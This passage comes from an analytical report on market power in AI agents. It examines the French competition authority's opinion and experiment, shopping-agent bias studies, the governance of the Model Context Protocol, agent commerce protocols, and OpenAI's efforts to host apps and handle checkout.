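People could limit the power of the big three by using several agents side by side. The Autorité finds that both consumers and businesses tend to do this, but its evidence is thin and consists largely of statements from respondents. One respondent wrote that consumers "can easily" change provider and that many use more than one. The opinion doesn't name this respondent, and a company with a large agent would have good reason to make those claims. The Autorité doesn't give figures for how many people use two agents or how often they put the same question to both.

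The last of these matters most to suppliers. The authority thinks people use several agents because basic versions are free and different agents suit different jobs. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans holidays with ChatGPT uses two agents, but a hotel can reach that person only through ChatGPT, so for the hotel this user single-homes. A survey that counted agents per person would therefore overstate how much competition between agents protects suppliers.

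Moving a task from one agent to another also has drawbacks. A consumer loses old conversations and the project folders that hold standing instructions. A business has to retrain staff and reconnect its tools, and is less productive for a while. Some businesses are also bound by multi-year contracts. Switching becomes harder as agents begin to act on users' behalf. An agent that sorts email and manages a calendar needs permissions for each application, and its user has usually spent time correcting its mistakes.

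In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for transferring the information an agent has about its user. The user pastes a prepared request for this information into the old agent, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France around the start of May. The Autorité sees three weaknesses in such tools. Not every company offers one, the company that owns the old agent could instruct it to refuse the request, and a one-time transfer doesn't help a person who wants to keep the same information in two agents. The Autorité recommends that users be able to switch without a significant loss of information or functions, but the recommendation isn't binding on companies.

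### How many shoppers arrive through agents

Agents currently send French shopping sites less than 5% of their visits, according to the Autorité, which reports that the share could approach 25% by 2030 (20% to 25% in the English summary). The forecast comes from "certain" respondents to the consultation, and the opinion includes no names, method or margin of error, so it is best read as what some firms in the trade expect.

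If the forecast is right and shopping visits divide among agents in the same proportions as Sensor Tower's users, ChatGPT would supply 46.4% of 25%, or about 12%, of a shop's visits. Most shops would survive losing those visits, but few would ignore a threat of it. At today's level, the same calculation gives a little over 2%.

The other routes are still much bigger. In the first half of 2024, a little over 48% of visits to French shopping sites came directly, and about 39% came from unpaid search results. Citing these numbers, the Autorité points out that search engines and price-comparison sites also came between shops and customers earlier, without cutting the shops off completely. Many shoppers remain wary of letting an agent buy for them. In a survey by Fevad, the French e-commerce federation, 57% said one reason was that they wanted to keep full control, while 46% cited payment security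 and 45% data privacy. Regular AI users were less reluctant.

Visits are a poor measure of an agent's influence. If an agent compares washing machines from ten shops and recommends one, that shop gets one visit and the other nine get none, even though the agent read their pages. Similarly, news sites get less than 1% of their visits from chatbots, compared with about 20% from Google's search and news services, because chatbot users often get the answer without clicking. Shops that lose visits from customers comparing products also lose the record of what those customers looked at before deciding. Retailers told the authority that this would make their own recommendations worse.

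### The French experiment

Between 20 and 30 May 2026, the Autorité tested which sites agents consult. Its staff used a language model to write 350 realistic questions from prospective buyers (100 about electronics, 100 about household appliances, 100 about transport and 50 about hotels) and checked them by hand. For each question about electronics or appliances, they added a second one asking for offers with prices at French retailers. They put all 550 questions to both ChatGPT and Gemini, with web search on, and recorded the sites each one used.

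The two agents drew on quite different sites. The table shows for how many of the 200 second questions each agent consulted each site. "At most" means the site was outside that agent's ten most consulted, so its count can't exceed the tenth site's.

| Site | Kind of site | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Discussion forum | 171 | at most 29 |
| Idealo | Price comparison | 32 | 174 |
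| Cdiscount | Retailer | at most 24 | 125 |
| Fnac | Retailer | 53 | 99 |
| Boulanger | Retailer | 47 | 87 |
| Darty | Retailer | 68 | 84 |

A shop's exposure can depend on technical details of how an AI assistant searches, even though nobody designed them with shops in mind. Cdiscount came up in more than 60% of Gemini's searches for priced offers and in at most 12% of ChatGPT's. Part of the gap arose because Gemini ran more than six web searches for each of these questions and ChatGPT about four. ChatGPT also often translated French questions into English before searching, which favoured British and American sites. The Spanish electronics retailer PcComponentes was among ChatGPT's ten most consulted sites but not among Gemini's.

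ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit but rarely cited it. It consulted the forum for 306 of the 350 first questions and cited it twice. For the 200 second questions, it consulted Reddit 171 times (85.5%) and never cited it. The Autorité reports this share as 49%, apparently because it divided by the 350 first questions. A user who checked the links under an answer would not know that forum posts had helped shape it.

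ChatGPT and Gemini both cited a wider range of sites for hotels than for transport. For 100 questions about transport, ChatGPT cited 42 different sites and Gemini 112. For only 50 questions about hotels, they cited 152 and 276. This fits the condition that suppliers must be interchangeable, since few companies sell French train tickets and thousands sell hotel rooms. SNCF Connect, the national railway's booking service, was among the ten most consulted sites for both agents.

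The authority says the results have no statistical significance. Its staff used APIs, which may behave differently from the apps people use, and Gemini's output listed the sites it consulted without showing which ones it cited. The biggest limitation for the question of control is that the test recorded sources but not which products or shops ranked highest. The authority also didn't vary anything, such as the order of the offers or a payment from a seller, to see whether the answers changed.

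### Position, order and sponsorship

Researchers have made such changes in simulated markets. In 2025, a team at Microsoft released *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source environment in which some agents shop for customers and others represent competing businesses. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The team ran it with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models.

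The strongest models came close to the best possible result for their customers when the search step gave them good candidates, but they did worse as the number of options grew. All the models also strongly preferred the first proposal they received, which gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying fast as from making a better offer. Even if an agent can reach many suppliers, it isn't usefully comparing them if it takes the first acceptable offer.

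In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, also from 2025, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a mock shopping site to test agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, randomly varying each product's position, price, ratings and labels. Position strongly affected what the agents bought, but the favoured positions differed between companies and between versions of the same model. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others completely, and a model update could reshuffle the sellers' shares. The agents were less likely to buy a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to buy one endorsed by the site.

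If an agent marks down anything labelled "sponsored", as in the finding on labels, openly labelled advertising is a weak way to influence it, and a seller would rather pay for a higher position or an endorsement. Users have the most trouble recognising those favours as paid.

Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may compare offers more thoroughly, and Allouah and colleagues found improvement on simple tasks with one clearly best product. But the position effects persisted across the versions they tested, even when the agent read plain text instead of a web page.

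### A model's bias and its owner's intentions

A preference for the first offer doesn't by itself give anyone control. Suppose five equally good hotels compete for 1,000 bookings, and the agent takes the first offer 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all five. A hotel that is always listed first gets 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of the bookings, and each of the others gets 8%. If the order is random for every request, each hotel averages 20%, or 200 bookings, so none gains from the bias in the long run, even though it makes the agent a worse shopper.

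If somebody can set the order, the same bias becomes valuable. In an illustrative case, a hotel that always comes first gets 680 bookings, 480 more than it would in random order. At a margin of $10 per booking, it would pay up to $4,800 for a permanent first place. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the advantage went to the supplier that replied fastest. An orchestrator that collects all the offers before passing them to the model could set the order itself, and wouldn't have to train the model to favour anyone.

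Owners already make some of these decisions. When a user asks what to buy, an agent typically shows a handful of offers, at least three, while a search engine usually shows ten links on its first page. The Autorité reports that the agent's publisher sets the number and layout of the offers in its instructions to the model. Users can ask for more options, but only if they think to. One publisher told the authority that agents give small merchants an equal chance because they match offers to what the user needs. Another respondent warned that small sellers who can't afford a deal with the agent's owner may become invisible.

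This establishes that owners have the means to steer, but the evidence that they have used them to favour a supplier is much weaker. The French experiment's most suggestive finding is which sites the two agents consulted most. ChatGPT consulted Reddit more than any other site, and OpenAI has had a content agreement with Reddit since May 2024. For the first questions, Gemini most often consulted YouTube, which Google owns. Both patterns have innocent explanations, because Reddit and YouTube hold enormous amounts of product advice, and Gemini made little use of YouTube once the user asked for prices. The authority doesn't claim that either tie caused the pattern.

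OpenAI and another publisher told the Autorité that a separate system displays advertisements and that the advertisements can't affect the agent's answer. The Autorité found no equivalent assurance for partnerships other than advertising. Advertisements could still influence buyers without changing the answer. In its opinion, the Autorité describes a format, still in testing, in which a user who clicks an advertisement starts a conversation with the advertiser. Some respondents fear that people will mistake this conversation for the agent's own advice.

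Google's search engine is the clearest precedent for how a firm that controls an AI agent might favour its own services. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice upheld the finding that Google had favoured its own price-comparison service in its search results. Regulators took many years to prove this. An agent would be harder to investigate than a page of search results because its answers vary with the user's history and the wording of each question.

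The experiments show bias, sometimes very large, in models that nobody had told to favour a particular seller. They don't show an owner deliberately directing customers to itself or to a partner. Detecting that would require comparing an agent's answers before and after its owner signed a deal, or with and without a rival product of the owner's own. The Autorité has published its questions, data and code, so anyone can put the same 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again after such a change.

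## The Model Context Protocol and other open standards for connecting agents

An agent can steer demand only among the services it can call. Until late 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a service, so 5 applications and 1,000 services would have needed 5,000 connectors. Anthropic then released the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open tool-calling protocol that each application and service has to implement only once, so the same 5 applications and 1,000 services now need 1,005 implementations.

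MCP's designers compare it to USB-C, the plug that fits most new phones and laptops, and MCP does let any service connect to any agent. But an agent also chooses which of its connected tools to use, which a laptop doesn't do with the printers plugged into it. An agent might therefore still capture the market, even if every service can connect to it and to its competitors.

### From a request to a tool call

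MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The *host* is the application the user talks to, such as Claude or ChatGPT. A *server* is the program through which a supplier offers its tools. For each server, the host creates a *client*, which exchanges messages only with that server. The host is therefore an orchestrator, and it reaches component services through servers.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, the host controls the connections, enforces consent, combines what the servers send and keeps the full conversation. A hotel's server, for example, receives the dates and the number of guests but can't read the rest of the chat or what the airline's server returned. This protects the user's privacy, and it also means that only the host has access to the whole task.

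MCP gives no supplier a right to a connection. When a user wants to book three nights in Lisbon, the host already controls which servers it will connect to. It may offer a directory of approved servers, let users enter the address of any other server, or leave the choice to an employer's IT department.

The client requests a list of tools from each connected server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. A hotel service might send the name "search_hotels", the description "Find available rooms in a city", and fields for the city, dates, number of guests and maximum price.

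The host then decides which of these descriptions the model will see. If 950 servers each offered 10 tools, and each tool took 100 words to describe, the model would have to read 950,000 words before the user's request. A host with many servers therefore needs a way to shortlist tools, and MCP leaves the method to the host. The host also has some control over tool names. When two servers offer a tool called "search", Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the host tell them apart, for instance by adding a label for the server.

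The order of the list may also matter. The specification recommends that each server always return its tools in the same order, because a model can process repeated text with less computation. A host that merges many lists has the same reason to keep the merged order fixed. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. The experiments didn't test whether models treat lists of tools the same way. If they do, a fixed order would give the tool at the top a lasting advantage, and the host would decide which tool that is.

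Next, the model compares the request with the tои descriptions and calls whichever tool seems to fit. The specification therefore calls tools "model-controlled". Suppliers write their own descriptions, so they can try to win calls by praising themselves. A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only. The host must treat such labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and it decides for itself which servers to trust.

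A search for rooms may need no login, but a booking usually does. To book, the user logs in with the supplier and approves the connection, and the supplier's login system issues the host a token, a digital key that the host sends with later calls. The July 2026 version of MCP requires the client to check which login system an approval came from. One client often deals with many servers, and without this check an attacker could trick it into sending one supplier's approval code to another.

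At this point, the supplier can also refuse to issue a token or offer some users fewer tools than others. Each request includes the name of the calling application, so the supplier can treat agents differently, although the application provides that name itself.

The host decides whether to ask the user before calling a tool. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that calls tools without asking can still comply.

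The client finally sends the tool's name and the inputs: Lisbon, the dates, two guests, at most €160 a night. The server returns a list of rooms, or an error message that helps the model correct its request. If the server needs another input, such as a choice of beds, it requests it, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The host passes the result to the model, which writes the reply. MCP lets the host control how many of the rooms the user sees and whether the reply names the service that found them.

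MCP Apps, an optional extension, lets a supplier show its own interactive page and branding in the conversation. The host still displays the page inside a sealed frame and applies its own consent checks to every action the user takes there.

### Who can change MCP

The MCP project adopted formal decision-making rules in summer 2025. That December, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) names eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. Each has one representative on the foundation's Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals for them. David Nalley, an AWS executive, chairs the governing board (Salivio, 2026). By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation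 had 305 member organisations.

Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, named individuals write the specification, not the board or the committee, and no company has a reserved seat. Anyone can propose a change. A group of Core Maintainers votes on proposals and approves changes that would break existing software. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The rules describe their role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a term common among programmers.

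Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. In April 2026, four months after the donation, MCP co-inventor David Soria Parra announced on the MCP blog that Den Delimarsky would become the second Lead Maintainer. Under an MCP proposal on succession, if one leaves, the other appoints the successor.

Anthropic would still find it hard to turn MCP against its competitors. Changes to the governance rules also need approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation's legal entity. More importantly, MCP's open-source licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a different version. If OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS did so, they could take much of the market with them, and suppliers would have little use for a protocol that only Claude followed.

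Routine changes now move more slowly too. In its account of the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol project promises to wait at least twelve months between deciding to retire a feature and removing it. It also requires a matching test in the official test suite before a change to the standard becomes final. The project's March 2026 roadmap proposed letting specialist working groups accept changes in their own fields, which would spread decisions more widely. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported significant progress on governance.

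Small technical decisions can still shift costs between hosts and suppliers. The July version marks a feature called "sampling" for retirement. Sampling lets a supplier's server use the host's model, and the recommended replacement is for the supplier to connect directly to a model provider. Suppliers whose tools rely on sampling will then have to pay for the model use that hosts had covered.

The maintainers' employers also have more in common with one another than with most suppliers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) brought together maintainers from AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which sell agents or the means to build them. Suppliers might want a rule requiring hosts to disclose how they shortlist tools. People whose employers run hosts would have to vote for it, and the two Anthropic employees could still veto it.

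### Ten thousand servers and 950 listings

At the end of 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active MCP servers and nearly 100 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build servers and clients. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main kits in July 2026. Downloads have grown rapidly, but they don't measure how many agents or services use the protocol, because one company's automated systems may download the same kit many times a day. The July announcement gives no total for servers or clients.

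Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists over 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day. This count is closer to what an ordinary user encounters than the worldwide total. If that total were still 10,000, about one server in ten would be in the directory. Many of the others are probably internal company tools or experiments whose makers never applied, so this share isn't an acceptance rate. But Anthropic decides which servers are listed, and a supplier needs a listing if it wants consumers to find it through Claude.

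Anthropic also gives the makers of listed servers a dashboard that shows how many people use their tools and where calls fail. Each maker sees its own results, but Anthropic can compare them all, which would help it absorb or re-rank suppliers if it chose to.

Agents already account for a large share of some suppliers' use. Honeycomb, a service that engineers use to find faults in software, reported that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. French shopping sites, by comparison, get less than 5% of their visits from agents. Honeycomb's customers are programmers, who adopted agents early, so its figure may not help much in predicting how soon hotels or shops will depend on agents.

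### Agents that delegate, shop and pay

MCP treats a service as a tool that performs a defined function. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a whole task to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do. Another agent can read the card, send a task and follow its progress. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare) reports that Google released A2A in April 2025 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

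A supplier that receives a whole task keeps more control over how to do it. A travel company's agent could choose the flights, hotel and transfer itself, whereas a hotel-search tool only answers the search. However, the delegating agent still decides who gets the task, and few companies seem to delegate this way so far. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 5 out of 22 AI firms use A2A.

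Shopping requires more than either protocol provides. Respondents told the Autorité de la concurrence that common standards would have to cover the shop's catalogue, actions such as filling a basket and paying, the user's identity and consent, and what happens after the sale. The Autorité cites an estimate by the software company Mirakl that fewer than 1% of French web pages let an agent recommend a product reliably. Mirakl published the estimate while launching a product to solve this problem.

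OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with retailers and payment firms. Both are open source, but merchants join them differently. Under ACP, a merchant applies to join the programme, regularly submits its catalogue, and builds the connections for ordering and payment. Under UCP, the merchant publishes a file on its own website, where agents can read which services it offers and which payment methods it accepts.

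| Protocol | What it connects | Who develops it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agents with tools and data | Maintainers at the Agentic AI Foundation, with two Anthropic employees in the lead |
| A2A | Agents with other agents | Google at first, now a project of the Agentic AI Foundation |
| ACP | Agents with shops, up to and including payment | OpenAI and Stripe |
| UCP | Agents with shops, up to and including payment | Google, with partners including Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe |
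| Agent Payment Protocol (AP2) | Agents with payment systems | Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Shops with agents, by telling genuine ones from malicious bots | Visa |

The application step lets ACP's operators refuse a shop even though the protocol is open source. Anyone may copy the protocol, but doing so won't get a shop into ChatGPT. UCP looks more open because a shop can publish a file without permission, but Google's agent can still ignore the file or rank the shop low.

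As long as the two standards coexist, a merchant that wants to reach every agent may have to support both. Large retailers can afford this, and small ones will probably rely on a company such as Shopify or Stripe to do it for them. Stripe is involved in both projects, so it stands to gain whichever one wins.

Payment firms could also gain power over agents. If shops came to rely on Visa's protocol to recognise genuine agents, an agent that failed Visa's test would lose access to those shops, however many users it had. Mastercard and American Express have launched their own payment systems for agents. Before the Autorité published its opinion in July 2026, several companies told it that no standard had yet prevailed, though MCP and AP2 seemed the most widely adopted and UCP was spreading quickly.

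### The French authority's concern

European competition law treats a common technical standard as an agreement between companies, and the European Commission considers most such agreements beneficial in its guidelines. The Autorité sees the same benefits in agent protocols. With a shared protocol, a small shop doesn't have to negotiate and build a separate connection for each agent, and it can sell through several at once without tying itself to one big platform.

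Most respondents to the authority's consultation nevertheless feared that a dominant company, or a small group that included one, would capture a protocol and impose its own conditions on everyone else. Some online retailers argued that if digital services come to centre on agents, whoever controls the standard will control the whole sector, because they could set excessive conditions for merchants and payment providers. These respondents didn't point to a company that had already done this.

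The Autorité is also concerned about how companies behave once a standard is in use. A firm could leave the protocol's text open but stop documenting or updating the connections that suppliers rely on. The Autorité recommends that companies develop commerce standards through a transparent, open and collaborative process, and that no dominant firm have excessive influence over them. It wants the standards to be as open as security allows, preferably with open-source code.

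MCP meets part of this recommendation. Its code is open and its maintainers must record their decisions where everyone in the project can see them, but two Anthropic employees have the final say. However, Anthropic is the smallest of the three leading agent makers, with about 10% of users by Sensor Tower's count. The concern applies more to the commerce protocols, because OpenAI and Google have the two most popular agents and each is developing the terms on which shops would sell through its agent.

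Control of a protocol also gives less power if agents can do without it. The maintainers' roundtable discussed the claim that agents that use a command line, where a program runs typed instructions, have made MCP less relevant. Such an agent can write a few lines of code to call a service's ordinary programming interface directly. A harmful change to MCP would push developers towards using these direct calls instead.

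### Whether open protocols disperse control

Those who expect open protocols to prevent capture are right that they make it easier for services to reach agents. The French government built an MCP server for its public data site, data.gouv.fr, and any agent can use it to search the site's datasets. The government didn't have to strike a deal with each agent's maker. Users also no longer have to wait for their agent's maker to build a connection to each service.

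Open standards can also make the orchestrator easier to replace. A company that has connected its documents to Claude through MCP can connect the same servers to a competing agent. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added two projects in October 2026 that also make switching easier. Agent Skills, from Anthropic, packages instructions so that they work in different agents. Open Responses, from OpenAI, gives developers a common way to call models from different providers. Open Responses also helps orchestrators, since a firm that can change models quickly is less vulnerable to being cut off by a model maker.

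MCP makes it technically possible for any tool to work with any agent, but the host still decides whether to connect the tool, show it to the model and use its answer. The host can do all of this without changing the protocol, so even perfectly neutral governance of MCP would leave these decisions with the host. Hydari and Muzaffar add that open access exists alongside negotiated partnerships and revenue-sharing deals. For example, two hotel services may use the same protocol while only one has a contract with the agent's owner.

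Hydari and Muzaffar also warn suppliers against adapting too closely to one orchestrator's extensions, permissions and ranking practices. MCP's new framework for extensions makes this a practical concern. A supplier that builds only on the common core can move easily between hosts, but one that depends on an extension only one host supports is limited to that host as a customer, even though the protocol is open.

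The opposing claim, that MCP makes suppliers easier to swap, is also partly right. Before MCP, a programmer had to rewrite the connector to replace one hotel service with another. Now the model reads the new tool's description when it needs the tool, so it can use it correctly even if one service calls a field "guests" and the other "occupancy". This works well for suppliers that sell roughly the same thing, but not for a service such as Zoom, which uses MCP to give agents access to what people said in their meetings. A rival's server may follow the same protocol, but it doesn't have the record of those meetings.

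The bargaining example can combine the two effects. Suppose a hotel service earns a margin of $10 per booking through an agent and would keep 10% of those bookings if the agent dropped it. The agent has no other hotel service connected, so it would lose $3 per booking by dropping this one. The service therefore pays the agent a fee of (0.9 × 10 − 3) / 2 = $3 per booking. If MCP lets twenty similar services connect, the agent loses nothing by dropping this one, and the fee rises to $4.50. If the twenty bid against one another for one place, the fee could reach $9.

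MCP also lets the service connect to other agents. If a third of the customers it would otherwise lose also consult one of these agents, the service keeps 40% of its bookings when the first agent drops it. Without bidding, the fee is then (0.6 × 10 − 0) / 2 = $3, the same as before. With these invented numbers, the protocol lowers the fee only if more than a third of those customers consult another agent. The service may still prefer the new arrangement if the cheap connection brings it enough extra bookings.

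The Autorité found that consumers tend to use different agents for different jobs. Connecting to five agents may therefore do little to strengthen the service's bargaining position.

Businesses are better placed than consumers to use the freedom that MCP offers. Under an extension to the protocol, an IT administrator can approve a server once for the whole company, and employees get access when they log in. The administrator then decides which suppliers the agent can reach, and has the expertise and budget to try another agent. Few people planning a holiday will open the list of connected servers, so the agent's maker will in practice choose suppliers for them.

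## ChatGPT as a platform for other companies' apps and sales

ChatGPT has more users than any other agent, so it is a good test of whether an agent's maker can use a large user base to gain power over suppliers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Since 2023, OpenAI has tried several times to bring other companies' software and shops into ChatGPT on terms it sets.

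### Plugins, GPTs and apps

OpenAI began in March 2023 with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia and Instacart. Developers joined from a waiting list and paid no fee. Users switched on the plugins they wanted, and the model used the plugins' descriptions to decide when to call one. Raza Habib, who ran the software company Humanloop, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023 and reported that plugins other than web browsing hadn't yet found a market. He said Altman suspected that companies wanted ChatGPT inside their apps rather than their apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024.

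The GPT Store followed in January 2024. A GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, with its own instructions and sometimes a link to an outside service. Any paying subscriber could build one, and OpenAI counted more than 3 million at the opening, many of them private. Users picked a GPT themselves, so ChatGPT made few choices for them. OpenAI didn't charge builders and promised to pay those in the United States whose GPTs were popular. But its terms let it remove a GPT "at any time for any reason without notice".

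In October 2025 OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a kit based on MCP that lets companies put their own interactive pages into a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI first called these products apps and now calls them plugins again. It opened a public directory of them that December. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Store*, users could name an app or pick it from a menu, and OpenAI was experimenting with suggesting apps based on a user's intent, habits and preferences. TechBriefly (2025) reported that apps that attracted users could also get a more prominent place in the directory or be recommended by ChatGPT. This would make popular apps more popular and make it hard for later ones to catch up.

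OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, dated December 2025, give developers few rights. OpenAI may reject or remove an app for any reason, although the developer can appeal. It guarantees no "particular placement, visibility, ranking, or level of promotion", including in ChatGPT's suggestions during conversations. Publishing costs little or nothing, but OpenAI reserves the right to charge for it later. Material changes to the terms take effect 15 days after OpenAI announces them, so a company that has spent months on an app may have only that long to accept them or leave.

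The same terms restrict developers' use of data more than OpenAI's. Developers may not use requests from ChatGPT to build models that compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI may use their apps' answers to develop its own services, as far as its agreement with each user allows.

OpenAI also bans suppliers from using descriptions to instruct the model to prefer one plugin over others. This protects honest suppliers from competitors that would promote themselves this way, but it doesn't restrict how OpenAI itself ranks suppliers.

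Few companies sold anything through these apps at first. When OpenAI made apps the centre of its shopping plans in March 2026, about 100 companies had an app in ChatGPT and only Instacart's included a checkout, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps*. Some developers complained of weak engagement and slow approval. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "still early in building this out", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

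### Five months of Instant Checkout

OpenAI had meanwhile tried to handle sales itself. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, using the commerce protocol it had developed with Stripe. A user who asked for hiking boots under $150 still got suggestions, but some now had a "Buy" button that let the user confirm the order, delivery and payment without leaving the chat (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that Etsy, Walmart and Shopify signed up early and that OpenAI planned to take a cut of each sale.

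OpenAI said at launch that it gave products with Instant Checkout no preference in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, offering Instant Checkout was one factor in how ChatGPT ranked them. A shop without it could rank below a rival selling the same item, which gave the shop a reason to join even if it disliked the fee.

Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live with Instant Checkout, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*. The others did not necessarily refuse. TechRound quotes Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, as saying that access was "gated" and that Shopify was waiting for the agent applications to "open the doors". OpenAI also had no system for collecting and paying US state sales taxes. EcomCrew takes this as a sign that sales never reached a meaningful scale, but it could equally have been a reason for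 OpenAI to admit so few shops.

The best evidence on shoppers comes from Walmart, which offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports that its *conversion rate*, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when users clicked through to Walmart's website. PPC Land traces the figure to a WIRED interview with Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president. One cause was that shoppers could buy only one item at a time. Briefly's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next* says they feared getting several parcels instead of one.

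Walmart didn't publish the underlying rates, but a hypothetical example shows why a gap of this size matters. Suppose a shop earns $10 per sale, and 3% of shoppers buy after clicking through but 1% buy in the chat. From 1,000 shoppers, the shop earns $300 through the link and $100 through the chat. OpenAI would have to pay the shop $20 for each in-chat sale to make up the difference, so the shop has no reason to pay OpenAI anything.

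The true effect of the checkout may be smaller, because Walmart appears to have compared different products, and people who click through to a shop may already be closer to buying. Walmart also had good reason to prefer sales on its own site, where it can show other products.

Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026. A spokesperson quoted by The Keyword said it was "transitioning to apps, where purchases can occur more seamlessly". ChatGPT would focus on helping people find and compare products. Walmart switched to a version of its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Danker told Axios, in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), that customers would get "the same personalized Walmart experience" wherever they started.

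OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* now recommends external checkout to most developers, which means the user chooses a product in ChatGPT and then pays on the merchant's site. A merchant can also let returning customers pay inside ChatGPT with a card they have saved with that merchant. OpenAI is still testing its own payment sheet, which can collect new card details, with selected marketplaces. It currently approves only plugins that sell physical goods.

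External checkout removes several of the problems because the merchant already has a basket that holds more than one item, a system for taxes and refunds, and often the customer's address. OpenAI avoids building all of this for thousands of shops, but gives up the easiest point at which to charge commission.

### Dots, sign-in and a wallet

OpenAI's next attempt relied less on shops. At its developer day on 29 September 2026, it introduced dots, personal agents that keep working when the user is away. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). That is far more than the roughly 100 firms in March, but the two counts may not cover the same things, and neither measures use.

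OpenAI also gave plugins their own panels and sidebar entries and made ChatGPT recommend them during conversations. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), OpenAI is changing how it ranks plugins, while users still choose which ones to use and approve each one's access. As suppliers gain more ways to reach users in ChatGPT, OpenAI gets more chances to decide which suppliers those users see.

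Some of those suppliers compete with OpenAI. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes OpenAI's new document suite as a replacement for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. When a dot worked in Google Docs through a browser, its edits appeared very slowly, but there was no such lag in OpenAI's documents. This is a case of envelopment. OpenAI doesn't have to make Google Docs worse, because a user who delegates writing to a dot will notice which documents it handles well.

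Notion is also among the first partners of "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people create or log in to accounts on other services with their ChatGPT identity. Other partners include Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Supabase and Vercel. According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, the partner receives the user's name, email address and profile picture, but not their conversations. OpenAI records which application the person signed in to and what permissions it requested. OpenAI says it uses these records for security and to run the service, but it could also use them to see which outside products its users value. People can usually sign in another way, so OpenAI can't yet cut partners off from their customers.

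With separate permission, some partners can also draw on the AI usage included in a customer's ChatGPT subscription. Shipper counts about 15 partners at launch. The partner saves the cost of running a model, but its product then depends on OpenAI's allowance and prices. This puts ChatGPT inside other companies' apps, which is what Altman reportedly thought those companies wanted in 2023.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user checks each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Shops keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service. OpenAI takes no cut for now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

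Instant Checkout required each merchant to build a connection, whereas a dot with a wallet can buy from a shop's existing website. OpenAI therefore no longer has to admit shops one by one, but shops can still block its agents. United Airlines said that week that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon already stopped them from buying. Other sites block agents by accident, or their fraud checks reject genuine purchases. OpenAI has published instructions for letting its agents through, but shops don't have to follow them.

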